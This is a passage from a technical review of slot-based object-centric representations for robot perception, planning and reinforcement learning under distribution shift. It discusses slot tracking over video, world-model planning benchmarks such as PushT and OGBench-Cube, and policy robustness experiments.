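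The variety of the training images mattered more than their number. Nearly all models trained on about 16,000 images from the easy set matched or beat their own results with 40,000 images from the medium set. If the same holds for robots, demonstrations with new kinds of objects may help more than extra demonstrations with the old ones.

### Unseen backgrounds and perfect descriptions

Kapl and colleagues also ran a test close to the tablecloth problem, placing the withheld MOVi-C objects in front of backgrounds that were absent from training. Accuracy changed by at most 0.5 points for any combination of backbone, representation and answering model. This is encouraging, but dense features were as stable as slots, so the test provides no evidence that slots give extra protection against new backgrounds. Accuracy also had little room to fall, since the scores were only about 3 to 14 points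 above the question-only baseline.

The most revealing control replaces the image with a list of the true properties of every visible object. No visual encoder can do better than this. With the larger answering model, accuracy on the hard sets still fell sharply between familiar and withheld object types:

| Hard training set | True properties | DINOSAURv2 slots | DINOv2 dense features |
|---|---|---|---|
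| CLEVRTex | 99.6 → 76.2 | 90.2 → 55.5 | 92.9 → 55.4 |
| Super-CLEVR | 97.1 → 67.0 | 87.3 → 52.1 | 85.2 → 51.7 |
| MOVi-C | 98.7 → 78.8 | 81.9 → 54.0 | 84.0 → 54.0 |

On CLEVRTex, the answering model lost 35 points with slots and 23 even with a perfect description of the scene. Much of the failure may therefore come from what the answering model learned rather than from the visual representation. The hard set contains only about 38 of the 192 object types, so the model can probably rely on shortcuts, such as guessing an object's material from its shape and size. A robot policy trained on a few objects could learn similar shortcuts, and better slots would not remove them.

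The network that copied properties in Schott and colleagues' experiments did not have this problem, but its task was far simpler than answering a question such as how many small metal objects stand to the left of a teapot, which requires the model to select, compare and count.

### Pretraining on the test worlds

The comparison between slots and dense features is not entirely fair. Kapl and colleagues trained a separate slot model on the images of each dataset variant for 300,000 steps, and did not train the dense encoders on the rendered worlds. The slot models did not see the withheld object types, but they could adapt to the shapes, materials and rendering style. Some of their advantage may come from this adaptation rather than from having one vector per object.

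The k-means and cross-attention controls are inconclusive because neither had the same pretraining as the slots. A better control would train another kind of seven-vector bottleneck to reconstruct the same features. Cross-attention performed poorly when trained this way, but it is unclear whether it needed more tuning or was unsuitable. Another option would be to train the dense encoders further on the unlabelled rendered images before comparing them with slots.

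Answering questions also differs from controlling a robot. The answering model picks one of at most 106 answers, so it can be correct with only a rough idea of where an object is. A gripper may need the position to within a centimetre, and a small error early in a movement can lead to situations that were not in the demonstrations. But a policy that picks up any cube can ignore colour, so it may be able to pick up an unfamiliar blue cube even if the model could not answer a question about that cube.

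## Whether a slot keeps following the same object over time

A robot policy receives a stream of frames, so each slot also has to keep referring to the same object. If slot 3 holds the cube in one frame and the gripper in the next, a policy that reads the cube's position from slot 3 will aim at the gripper, even if both masks are perfect.

Planners can fail in the same way. A simple planner might compare the current slots with the slots of a goal image:

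$$C = \sum_k \lVert s_k - s_k^{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

Suppose each slot stores one object's coordinate, and a planner moves the robot's arm to minimize $C$, the sum of squared differences between the current slots and the goal slots. The goal has the cube at 2 and the gripper at 8. When the robot reaches this state, $C$ should be 0, but if the two slots have swapped objects, $C = 36 + 36 = 72$ and the planner keeps moving the arm. The planner in *Slot-MPC* (2026) takes its slots from SAVi, a video model designed to keep each slot on the same object over time. A policy that treats the slots as an unordered set can tolerate swaps, but not if it compares slots between frames, for instance to estimate the cube's speed.

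### Why slots change objects

Slots are interchangeable, so a model that starts afresh in every frame may put the same object in different slots from one frame to the next. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning*, using YouTube-VIS, a collection of real videos. On single frames, a model that processed each frame independently had an ARI of 41.7, against 41.9 for SlotContrast, a model built for video. Over whole videos, where objects switching slots counts as an error, the frame-by-frame model scored 12.1 and SlotContrast scored 32.1.

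Occlusion can also make a slot lose its object. Suppose the cube is hidden and ten patches are visible. The cube's slot gets a weight of 0.05 on each patch, and another slot gets 0.95. Slot Attention divides each slot's weights by their total, 0.5 for the cube's slot and 9.5 for the other, so every patch ends up with a weight of 0.1 in both slots. Both slots then receive the same average of the visible patches, which overwrites the cube's description. In one video from *TSA*, a kayaker disappears behind a capsized kayak, the kayaker's slot shifts to the hull, and a different slot follows the kayaker afterwards.

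Objects that enter or leave the scene cause problems because the number of slots is fixed. A new object may have to share a slot, and when an object leaves, its slot starts to cover something else.

### Passing slots forward

SAVi, which *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video* (2021) introduced, uses a small network $P$ to predict each frame's starting slots $Q_t$ from the previous slots. Slot Attention then corrects them using the new frame's features $F_t$:

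$$Q_t = P(S_{t-1}), \qquad S_t = \text{SlotAttention}(F_t, Q_t)$$

The cube's starting slot already resembles the cube, so the model will usually assign the cube's patches to it again. But training the model to reconstruct each frame does not directly penalise slots for swapping objects.

VideoSAUR, the model in *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities* (2023), adds information about motion. It compares each patch $i$ with every patch $j$ of a later frame and turns the similarities into probabilities $p_{ij}$. The decoder has to predict these from the current slots, which gives a loss of the form

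$$\mathcal L_{\text{sim}} = -\frac1N\sum_i\sum_j p_{ij}\log \hat p_{ij}.$$

The patches of a moving cube travel together, so one slot can describe their motion efficiently. But the loss doesn't compare slots between frames, and its target is misleading for a patch that has disappeared by the later frame.

Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues (2024), in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots*, compare the slots themselves. Their model, SlotContrast, reconstructs backbone features and adds a contrastive loss. For slot $i$ in frame $t-1$, the loss is

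$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(s_{t-1}^{i}, s_t^{i})/\tau)}{\sum_m \exp(\text{sim}(s_{t-1}^{i}, s_t^{m})/\tau)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity, $\tau = 0.1$, and $m$ runs over the next-frame slots of all videos in the training batch. Suppose there are only two slots, and the cube's old slot has a similarity of 0.9 with the new slot in the same place and 0.5 with the other. The loss is then 0.02. If the slots swap, it rises to 4.02.

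Comparing slots only within one video would let the model take a shortcut by starting with very different slots and keeping them different whatever the video showed. Comparing slots across videos as well removes this shortcut, because all videos share the same learned starting slots.

The table gives FG-ARI and mBO over whole videos. MOVi-E has more objects than MOVi-C and a moving camera.

| Model | MOVi-C | MOVi-E | YouTube-VIS |
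|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 49.7 / 27.4 | 79.8 / 28.4 | 35.3 / 31.4 |
| VideoSAUR | 64.8 / 38.9 | 73.9 / 35.6 | 28.9 / 26.3 |
| VideoSAUR with DINOv2 | 62.1 / 25.5 | 77.1 / 34.4 | 31.2 / 29.7 |
| SlotContrast | 69.3 / 32.7 | 82.9 / 29.2 | 38.0 / 33.7 |

The contrastive loss added nearly 20 points of FG-ARI on MOVi-C but only about three on the other datasets. On MOVi-C, it helped slots separate objects within each frame and follow the same objects over time. Per-frame FG-ARI rose from 64.0 to 75.1, and the drop in FG-ARI from single frames to whole videos shrank from 14 points to 6. VideoSAUR still had sharper masks on the synthetic videos. For MOVi-C objects that disappeared completely and came back, the contrastive loss raised mBO from 16% to 21%, which is still poor.

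### Better starting slots

The choice of starting slots can matter more than the contrastive loss. SlotContrast with random starting slots scored 75.3 on MOVi-E, while a model trained only to reconstruct, but with learned starting slots, scored 79.8. However, even learned starting slots contain no information about the specific video being processed.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences*, address this with SmoothSA. Before Slot Attention processes the first frame, a small network uses the image features to adjust the starting slots. It learns to predict the slots that Slot Attention will eventually produce. The model then makes three attention passes on the first frame and one on each later frame, where the slots already describe the scene.

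SmoothSA builds on RandSF.Q, a model whose predictor also sees the new frame's features. On YouTube-VIS HQ, a version of YouTube-VIS with cleaner masks, it raised FG-ARI from 58.0 to 63.0. Its effect on object identity is less encouraging. On MOVi-C, where both models received the objects' boxes in the first frame, mBO rose from 29.2 to 31.7, but whole-video ARI fell from 65.4 to 50.9. The tracking score HOTA fell from 33.9 to 26.9 in *TSA*'s comparison.

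The slots' content shows a similar trade-off. A probe predicted the object's class correctly 90.4% of the time from SmoothSA's slots and 85.8% from SlotContrast's, but its predicted boxes overlapped the true ones by only 42.6% with SmoothSA, compared with 51.5% with SlotContrast. The older model, SlotContrast, might therefore be better for controlling a gripper, which depends on knowing where the object is.

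### Whether a learned predictor is necessary

Li and colleagues removed SlotContrast's predictor and copied the previous frame's slots instead, so that $Q_t = S_{t-1}$. On YouTube-VIS, FG-ARI was 36.6 with copying and 36.3 with the predictor, a difference well within the variation between seeds. They conclude that keeping identities depends on finding correspondences and doesn't require predicting motion.

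Their own method, Grounded Correspondence, has no learned parameters for tracking. In every frame it does the following:

1. It scores each patch by its similarity to its neighbours, minus a penalty for similarity to the image's average feature. High scores tend to fall near the centres of objects.
2. It uses the best patch as a starting slot, lowers the scores of similar patches, and repeats this until it has $K$ starting slots.
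3. It runs one pass of Slot Attention.
4. It pairs the new slots with those of the previous frame by the Hungarian algorithm, using cosine distance as the cost, and reorders them.

Matching slots between frames raised FG-ARI from SlotContrast's 58.0 to 73.7 on MOVi-D, a crowded synthetic dataset, and from 68.9 to 75.7 on MOVi-E. On YouTube-VIS it scored 33.1, lower than either copying or the learned predictor. It also compares only consecutive frames, so it cannot recover an object's identity after an occlusion.

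The experiment with copied slots is good evidence that this predictor was redundant, but weaker evidence against prediction in general. Li and colleagues also found that, with copying, the best match for each slot was always the slot in the same place one frame earlier. This shows that slots change gradually, but a slot that drifted slowly from the kayaker to the hull could pass the same test.

A later ablation points the other way. In *Semantic Slots for Video Object-Centric Learning*, Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026) gave VideoSAUR a decoder with access to the frame's own features. Removing only the predictor then cut mBO on YouTube-VIS from 59.8 to 43.7. The need for a predictor evidently depends on the rest of the model, although these are single figures without error bars, and a single attention pass oddly did worse than none.

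Sabri and colleagues nevertheless drop the predictor too, and train their model, SemanticSlots, only on still images. Its decoder can look up where things are, so the slots need to describe only what those things are. The model reached an mBO of 60.8 when the first frame's slots were reused for the entire video and 62.8 when the slots were refreshed in every frame, compared with 41.5 for the best earlier model. Most of this gain seems to come from the decoder, since VideoSAUR reached 59.8 with the same decoder.

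If slots don't encode position, a robot policy that receives only the slots might lack the information it needs to reach for an object, because the object's location would be in the decoder's attention map. The model can also confuse identical objects, such as two red cubes.

### Separating identity from appearance

A slot that reconstructs the current frame must change when the cube turns or moves into shadow, but a slot that identifies the cube should stay the same. *Dual-State Slot Attention* therefore keeps the identity vector separate from a second vector, the local state, which collects patch features and reconstructs the frame. A recurrent network updates the identity vector from the local state. The contrastive loss applies only to the identity vector and doesn't alter the local state. Both vectors help form the starting slot for the next frame.

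The model also weakens the updates of hidden objects by multiplying each normalised patch weight by the square root of the original weight. In the earlier example, this would scale the update to the hidden cube's slot by $\sqrt{0.05} \approx 0.22$ and the update to the other slot by 0.97.

On 53 MOVi-C videos in which an object vanished completely and returned, whole-video ARI was 71.3, compared with 69.1 for RandSF.Q and 47.4 for SlotContrast. The local and identity states specialise somewhat. Probes predicted the object's class about equally well from both, but boxes predicted from the local state overlapped the true ones by 52.6%, compared with 45.2% for the identity state. A policy should therefore probably read object positions from the local state.

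*TSA* goes further and lets the model switch a slot off. A small network estimates an activation $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each slot, without labels for visibility, and mixes the proposed new slot $\tilde s_t$ with the old one:

$$s_t = \alpha\,\tilde s_t + (1-\alpha)\,s_{t-1}$$

If $\alpha$ is near 0, the slot keeps its old content and the decoder ignores it. The table compares the models on YouTube-VIS HQ, all with the same small backbone.

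| Model | FG-ARI | HOTA | IDF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoSAUR | 49.2 | 16.9 | 6.3 |
| SlotContrast | 49.4 | 18.8 | 8.7 |
| RandSF.Q | 58.0 | 21.6 | 15.1 |
| SmoothSA | 63.0 | 22.7 | 16.2 |
| Dual-State Slot Attention | 70.1 | 30.8 | 28.7 |
| TSA | 76.3 | 44.3 | 46.7 |

SlotContrast scores 49.4 here but 38.0 in its own paper, so scores from different versions of YouTube-VIS are not comparable. The older models also look much weaker on the identity scores than on FG-ARI. SlotContrast's IDF1 is only 2.4 points above VideoSAUR's.

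On OVIS, a set of long videos with heavy occlusion, TSA had a HOTA of 23.7 for objects hidden for more than 20 frames, while SmoothSA had 3.7. TSA also had a large lead for objects that were never hidden, at 36.6 against 7.2, so better memory during occlusion can't be the whole explanation. Switching off surplus slots may also stop them from splitting visible objects.

### Consistency without an extra loss

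Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Occam's Razor*, remove the contrastive loss. Their xSSC method reserves three quarters of each slot's numbers for lasting properties and one quarter for changing ones. During training, the model reconstructs either the current frame or the previous one, with equal probability. To reconstruct the previous frame, it combines the lasting part of each current slot with the changing part of the same-numbered slot from the previous frame. If slot 3 had switched from the cube to the gripper, the decoder would receive the gripper's appearance with the cube's position, and the reconstruction would be less accurate.

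Replacing the contrastive loss in SmoothSA with xSSC raised the sum of four mask scores (ARI, FG-ARI, mBO and mIoU) on YouTube-VIS HQ from a published 182.6 to about 188, a gain of between one and two points per score on average. Probes on the slots also improved slightly, from 90.4% to 91.4% for object class and from 42.6% to 43.5% for box overlap. For SlotContrast, training memory fell from 4.63 to 4.46 GB. The gains are modest, but they suggest that the explicit contrastive loss is unnecessary. Identical objects and long occlusions remain difficult.

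### Familiar videos and new environments

None of these methods has been tested under a controlled change of lighting, texture or background. Researchers usually train on some videos from a dataset and test on others. Manasyan and colleagues, for example, split the annotated YouTube-VIS videos into 2,775 for training and 210 for testing. Such videos contain plenty of motion, blur and occlusion, but tracking objects well in them does not show that the slots would remain stable in a new environment.

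Sabri and colleagues came closest to a shift test. They computed slots from one image and decoded them against a copy of that image shifted sideways. Their decoder placed the object in its new position, while two older decoders placed it in the old one. The test changes only position, not appearance.

The best settings for Grounded Correspondence depend on the dataset. Enlarging the neighbourhood in its patch score from one to three patches cut FG-ARI on MOVi-E from 75.7 to 49.5 but made almost no difference on YouTube-VIS. This is some reason for caution, because a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would have no labelled masks for choosing the setting.

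Re-rendering the MOVi videos with new textures or dimmer lighting would test this directly. Per-frame FG-ARI would measure how well the slots separate objects, and HOTA would measure whether each slot keeps following the same one. A lighting change that affects all patches alike may rarely make a slot switch objects, since a red cube's old slot only has to match the cube's patches better than the other slots do. A new tablecloth with red squares could be harder, because its patches might also match the cube's slot.

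## Planning with object-based world models under shift

To reach a goal image, a planner has to predict how the current slots will change after each possible sequence of actions, then compare the predicted slots with those of the goal image. New lighting or a new tablecloth can cause errors in the slots, the predictions and the comparison.

The network that makes the predictions, called a world model, learns from recordings of a robot's actions and doesn't need rewards. Nazirjonov and colleagues ran the main study of slot-based world models under shift. Most of their results concern PushT, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface until both match a goal image. Their planner uses a standard search procedure, the cross-entropy method:

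1. The encoder turns the current image and the goal image into slots.
2. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, each 25 time steps long.
3. The world model predicts the slots at the end of each sequence, in five jumps of five time steps.
4. The planner keeps the 30 sequences that end nearest the goal and draws 300 new ones that resemble them.
5. After 30 rounds, the robot carries out the plan that the search has settled on.

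Each plan requires 9,000 action sequences and 45,000 predictions. The robot then moves for all 25 steps before the planner receives a new image, so an error in the first image can affect the whole movement.

### How a shift changes the chosen plan

"Nearest the goal" means the lowest cost. This is the squared distance from the previous section, now averaged over the $M$ vectors of any representation, with $\hat z_m$ for the predicted vectors:

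$$J = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert \hat z_m - z_m^{\text{goal}}\rVert^2.$$

The study compares three kinds of representation:

- **Slots:** $M$ is the number of slots, which is four on PushT. The encoder is SlotContrast, the video model that trains slots to keep following the same object.
- **Patches:** $M$ is the number of image patches. This is the cost in DINO-WM, a world model that Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built on the frozen DINOv2 backbone.
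- **A global vector:** $M=1$. This is the cost in LeWM, the model from *LeWorldModel* (2026), which trains its encoder and predictor together from scratch.

If an encoder lets slots swap objects, the planner has to match predicted slots to goal slots each time it computes the cost.

Suppose a single number encodes the block's position and the goal is 2.0. Plan A would bring the block to 2.0 and plan B to 1.7, so their costs are 0 and 0.09. A new lamp then shifts every position code up by 0.3. If the goal photograph predates the new lamp and the world model carries the error forward, the predicted codes become 2.3 and 2.0, and the planner wrongly chooses B. If the goal photograph was taken under the new lamp, its code also rises to 2.3, and the planner chooses A.

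More generally, let $e$ be the difference between a plan's predicted code and the goal code, and let $\delta$ be an error that affects only the current image. The cost becomes

$$\lVert e+\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert e\rVert^2 + 2\,e\cdot\delta + \lVert\delta\rVert^2.$$

The last term is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the choice, but the middle term does because $e$ depends on the plan. A new goal photograph removes $\delta$ only if the world model still predicts correctly from the altered codes. It may not, since it wasn't trained on such codes.

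The type of representation also determines how much each object contributes to the planning cost. If the block covers 10 of 196 patches, it supplies about 5% of the terms in a patch cost, but 25% of the terms in a cost with four slots. Errors from a new background would therefore matter less with slots, as long as they stay in the background's slot, which is a plausible reason to expect slots to help a planner under shift.

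### Slots in familiar scenes

Slots also discard some of the detail that planners need. Zhou and colleagues found that DINO-WM solved 90% of PushT trials with patch features but only 44% with a global vector from a DINO backbone.

*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec et al., 2026) tested how much information four slots retain. DINO-WM succeeded in 91.3% of the paper's PushT trials. Replacing its patches with VideoSAUR slots while keeping the same predictor reduced success to 60.7%. A predictor that processes the recent past and the future jointly raised it to 76.0%.

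The full model, C-JEPA, reached 88.7% through harder training, which hides one object's slot in every recent frame except the earliest and makes the predictor infer the missing states from everything else. Because its input was about 1% as large as DINO-WM's, C-JEPA took 673 seconds to plan and run 50 trials, compared with 5,763 for DINO-WM.

*Slot-MPC* uses slots to plan in four simulated robot-arm tasks. It starts with actions suggested by a policy trained on a few expert demonstrations and improves them by gradient descent on the planning objective, instead of sampling many action sequences. The table gives success rates in percent over 50 trials.

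| Version | Button press | Lever pull | Stack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Slot-MPC | 64 | 52 | 42 | 22 |
| Without slots | 62 | 48 | 20 | 4 |
| Policy alone, no planning | 64 | 52 | 36 | 18 |
| Planning without the policy | 32 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| DINO-WM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Slots made a clear difference on the two harder tasks, Stack and Square. Planning added little, since the policy alone did as well on the easier tasks and came within six points on the others. DINO-WM's zeros are partly due to its having no policy to suggest actions, unlike Slot-MPC, which also scored 0 on Stack and Square without its policy. Slot-MPC's advantage in speed is much clearer, with one planning step taking about 0.4 seconds, compared with 144 seconds for DINO-WM.

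When the planner's cost function compared slot masks instead of slot vectors, success on Stack fell from 42% to 30%, because masks give more weight to the background and to large objects.

*Slot-MPC* claims that its model generalizes strongly to new situations, but Nazirjonov and colleagues note that both it and C-JEPA were evaluated only in-distribution. The results for both models show that slots can support planning in familiar scenes, which is necessary for robustness but only weak evidence of it.

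### Better slots and simpler training

C-JEPA planned well even though VideoSAUR's slots on PushT split objects and mixed them with the background. But Nazirjonov and colleagues compared SlotContrast checkpoints with the same type of predictor and the same planner, and their results suggest that separating objects does matter for planning.

On PushT, planning success had a correlation of 0.96 with FG-ARI and 0.94 with mBO. Gains in planning success levelled off once the slots separated the objects well. They levelled off much earlier on OGBench-Cube, where a simulated arm moves a small cube. The large arm dominates the mask scores there, so the scores are a poor measure of how well the slots capture the cube.

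The correlation is strong evidence that better-trained slots help, but it doesn't isolate the effect of separating objects. A later version of SlotContrast may also encode positions more precisely, which could improve planning even if the masks stayed the same.

The next experiment tested whether C-JEPA's two additions still help when the slots are better. C-JEPA hides slots during training, and it gives the world model proprioception, the robot's own measurement of its position and motion, as an extra input. The table shows success on PushT in percent.

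| Encoder and input | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast, with proprioception | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast, without | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR, with proprioception | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| VideoSAUR, without | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

The minimal model reached 84.7% with SlotContrast, while the full C-JEPA recipe reached 85.3% with VideoSAUR's weaker slots. Each figure averages three seeds with 50 goals each, so the two results differ by one trial out of 150. The minimal model scored ten points higher with SlotContrast than with VideoSAUR. That difference is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

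The table also casts doubt on the explanation for C-JEPA's success. Nam and colleagues argue that hiding a slot forces the predictor to learn how objects affect each other. With VideoSAUR and proprioception, hiding one slot raised success by 12 points, about as much as in Nam and colleagues' experiments, but without proprioception it lowered success by 23 points. If the predictor had mainly learned object interactions from visual input, hiding slots should have helped in both cases. Nazirjonov and colleagues suspect a shortcut through proprioception. For example, the disc's measured position could reveal what belongs in its hidden slot.

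### Changes in colour, size and shape

For the shift tests, each model trained on one standard version of a task and then planned in versions with one factor changed.

| What changed | PushT | OGBench-Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Object colour | New colours for the disc, block or goal marker | New colours for the cube or arm |
| Object size | Disc or block half as large, or 1.5 times as large | Cube size 12 or 28 mm instead of 20 mm |
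| Background | Red, blue or black instead of white | Brown or magenta floor instead of slate |
| Clutter | An added grey or magenta distractor | Not tested |
| Object shape | The disc becomes an L, square or plus; the T becomes an L, square or I | Not tested |
| Camera and light | Not tested | Camera turned by 5°, dimmer or brighter light |

On PushT, the slot model's success rate fell the least overall. When only the appearance of objects changed, DINO-WM's success rate fell moderately and LeWM's collapsed. A new background colour hurt all three models, especially LeWM, whose single vector encodes both the background and the objects.

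On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their original success rates under every change. LeWM held up fairly well under new colours and sizes, but a new floor colour or camera angle reduced its success rate almost to that of random actions.

Every model failed when the shape of an object changed. A square block turns differently from a T when the disc pushes it, so a world model that has learned only how a T moves will predict the wrong outcome even if the slots describe the square perfectly. Training on more shapes may not solve this. Zhou and colleagues trained DINO-WM on four block shapes, and it succeeded in only 34% of trials with new shapes, while the best competing model reached 18%.

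### Whether the slots made the difference

The slot model's lead over DINO-WM may not come from its slots, because the two models also differ in backbone, predictor and training. The slots group features from DINOv3, while DINO-WM plans with features from the older DINOv2. SlotContrast was trained on the tasks' own images, whereas DINO-WM used its backbone without further training. A fairer test would give DINOv3 patches to the same predictor and train a compression of them without object slots on the same images.

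Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute most of the robustness to frozen pretrained features, which the slot model and DINO-WM use and LeWM does not. That is plausible, but LeWM is also the only model in the comparison that uses a single global vector. Because the study includes no model with both a frozen backbone and a global vector, it can't separate the benefit of pretraining from the benefit of keeping spatial detail.

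Small differences could also be due to chance. With 150 trials and success near 60%, the difference between two models has a standard error of almost six points. A gap of less than about 11 points on a single variation is therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

On OGBench-Cube, raw success rates understate the effect of a shift because random actions already succeed 48% of the time. A trial counts as successful whenever the cube ends within 4 cm of its goal, wherever the arm is. The slot model scored 72.7% without a shift. If a shift lowered this to 60%, the model would keep 83% of its raw success rate but only about half of its advantage over random actions.

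The shifts were fairly mild. The backgrounds were plain colours with no patterns, and one of the new cube colours was red instead of crimson. No test changed an object's weight or friction. *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction* (2026) does test changes in mass and damping, as well as blur, noise and darkening, but none of its three world models, which include LeWM and DINO-WM, is a slot model.

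### Conflicting results for DINO-WM

DINO-WM looked much more fragile in another test. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) tested it on PushT in *stable-worldmodel-v1*, the paper that introduced the software Nazirjonov and colleagues used. DINO-WM succeeded in 94% of trials without a shift, but in only 18% with a new block colour, 10% with a new background colour and 8% with a new block shape.

The new colours may not explain most of this drop. Success was also only 12% when the experimenters changed the disc's angle, although a plain disc looks the same at any angle. It was 12% even with nothing changed when the goals came from a robot moving at random instead of from expert demonstrations. If the altered trials also used goals from random movement, the baseline should be 12% rather than 94%, and the new colours would have made little difference.

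*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) found more moderate losses on a maze task, where DINO-WM lost between 10% and 40% of its original success, depending on the new background. These losses fit better with the results of Nazirjonov and colleagues, but they show that a planner using frozen pretrained features can still fail more often on new backgrounds.

### Training attention on movement instead of pixels

Slot models learn by reconstructing images, so a large, detailed tablecloth can take up much of their capacity. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) designed the world model in *STARWM* to avoid this by learning where to look from how the scene changes. They train a policy on the model's predictions rather than searching for a plan, but the model's way of selecting image regions could also be useful to a planner.

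A few learned queries, four in the main control experiments, each attend to part of the image. Unlike slots, the queries don't compete for patches, so several can attend to the same place. Two losses train the attention:

- **Inverse dynamics:** the model predicts which action the robot took from the attended features before and after it. This favours regions that the robot's actions change.
- **Temporal contrast:** attended features from consecutive frames should resemble each other more than features from unrelated frames. This favours content that stays consistent over time.

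Reconstruction trains the description of the attended regions but can't change which regions the queries attend to. A separate background code helps to reconstruct the rest of the image, but the world model doesn't use it to make predictions.

The tests placed simulated bodies in front of natural video. StarWM earned the highest reward on five of six tasks when every frame had a random background, but its performance collapsed if other training signals could also influence the attention. R2-Dreamer, which does not reconstruct images, did better on most tasks when the background was a continuous video. Such a video also stays consistent over time, so the contrastive loss can draw attention to it.

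StarWM can also lose objects that the robot doesn't control. In a task where an arm has to reach a fixed target, StarWM scored 690 with random backgrounds but 391 with continuous video. Also training the attention to predict rewards raised the score with video to 789. In a task where the robot has to catch a swinging ball in a cup, StarWM scored about 100 with either background, compared with about 300 when the attention also learned from rewards.

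This would be a serious problem for a planner that has a goal image but no rewards. A cube that lies still until the gripper touches it provides no training signal for the inverse-dynamics loss, while a model could satisfy the contrastive loss by encoding a tablecloth that stays in place throughout a recording. The models were also trained with video backgrounds, so these experiments show how well they learn to ignore distractions, but not how they respond to a background they haven't seen before.

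### Stability across training runs

Retraining can also change what a model attends to, even if the data stay the same. Xu and Grefenstette (2026), in *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients*, found a striking example while trying to speed up planning with patches. They kept only 128 of 256 patches and compared ways of choosing them. One way is to keep the patches that receive the most attention in the predictor. Their own method, CostGrad, scores each patch by how strongly a small change in its features $z_j$ would alter the planning cost:

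$$s_j = \lVert \nabla_{z_j} J \rVert$$

Three predictors trained from different random seeds on Wall, a task in which a dot has to pass through a gap in a wall, had practically the same prediction error, but their attention selected different patches. The average overlap (intersection over union) was 0.44, only slightly better than the 0.33 or so expected from two random halves of the image. Planning success with these selections varied by 50 percentage points between the predictors. CostGrad's selections overlapped by more than 0.82, and success hardly varied.

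A good prediction score therefore doesn't guarantee that attention will focus on the same regions after retraining, or on regions that matter for the task. The experiment used patches without slots and included no distribution shift, so it is only indirect evidence about slot models. But Slot Attention also learns its assignments from a loss that doesn't involve the robot's task. One could test whether slots have the same problem by training several slot encoders from different seeds and comparing their masks and planning success before and after a shift.

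CostGrad's results also give some support to the idea that irrelevant background patches disturb the planning cost. On Wall, removing half of the patches raised success from 84.7% to 92.0%. However, the gain depended on how the predictor received the robot's actions. In a predictor that attaches the action to every patch, as DINO-WM does, the same method lowered average success from 85.1% to 80.0%, no better than removing patches at random. Xu and Grefenstette found that removing the selected patches distorted this predictor's response to actions. Even if a representation keeps the relevant objects and drops the background, the world model may need training on that reduced input before it can plan well.

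## Policies trained by reward

The planners in the previous section search for new actions whenever they receive an image. A policy trained by reinforcement learning does this work in advance. It tries out actions, usually in simulation, receives a reward $r_t$ at each time step, and gradually learns to choose actions that maximise the expected total

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big],$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less.

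Most of the policies below take their input from a frozen encoder, trained beforehand on unlabelled images. The alternative is to train the encoder and the policy together, so that the reward also shapes the representation. A frozen encoder keeps whatever helped it reconstruct images, including details irrelevant to the task, such as a tablecloth. Joint training could in principle discard these details, but the reward often provides little training signal for doing so.

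### Why a policy may rely on the tablecloth

Suppose the reward is highest when the gripper moves to the cube's position $p$, measured in centimetres. The policy also receives a code $c$ for the tablecloth, which equals $c_0$ throughout training. Now consider all policies of the form

$$a = p + w\,(c - c_0).$$

In training the second term is always zero, so every value of $w$ gives the same reward. If a new cloth raises $c$ by 4, a policy with $w=0.5$ misses the cube by 2 cm, even though the encoder still outputs $p$ correctly. Slots would put $p$ and $c$ in separate vectors, but the policy would still receive both.

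Training with many different cloths or penalising the size of the policy's weights would push $w$ towards zero. The problem gets worse if the cloth's colour is correlated with the cube's position in training, because relying on the cloth increases the reward when the position code is noisy.

Pretraining the encoder on a large and varied set of images doesn't reliably help. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests agents that learn a world model as well as a policy. Under distribution shift, most of the pretrained encoders did no better than encoders trained from scratch with the agent, and only one, VC-1, did well in both test domains.

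### Disentangled codes on a robot finger

The largest experiments on this question use a single disentangled vector for the whole scene instead of slots. Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, built a dataset of a million simulated images and 1,809 real photographs of a robot finger with three joints moving around a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. They trained 1,080 variational autoencoders and used probes to read the joint angles and the cube's position and rotation from the codes. The codes were highly disentangled only when training used pairs of images that differed in a single property.

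Probes made smaller errors on more disentangled codes when the cube's colour was missing from the probe's training data but present in the encoder's. The correlation was strong for probes built from decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time, and mild for small neural networks. It weakened when the colour was missing from the encoder's training data as well, and on photographs it was minor at best. Adding noise to the encoder's training images helped much more than disentanglement did. With noise, the average error in the cube's position on photographs was below 5% of the cube's range on each axis, or about 1 cm.

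In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) then tested whether the same holds for policies. They trained 240 encoders that compress each image to ten numbers, froze them, and trained 11,520 policies to reach the cube or push it to a goal. The policies also received the measured joint angles, and during training they saw cubes in only four colours.

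Many policies for the reaching task proved robust:

- **Sphere in a familiar colour:** when a sphere replaced the cube, every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average.
- **Sphere in a colour new to the encoder:** almost 70% of policies still did so.
- **Real robot, green or blue cube:** about 80% of 50 selected policies placed the finger within 5 cm, with no further training.

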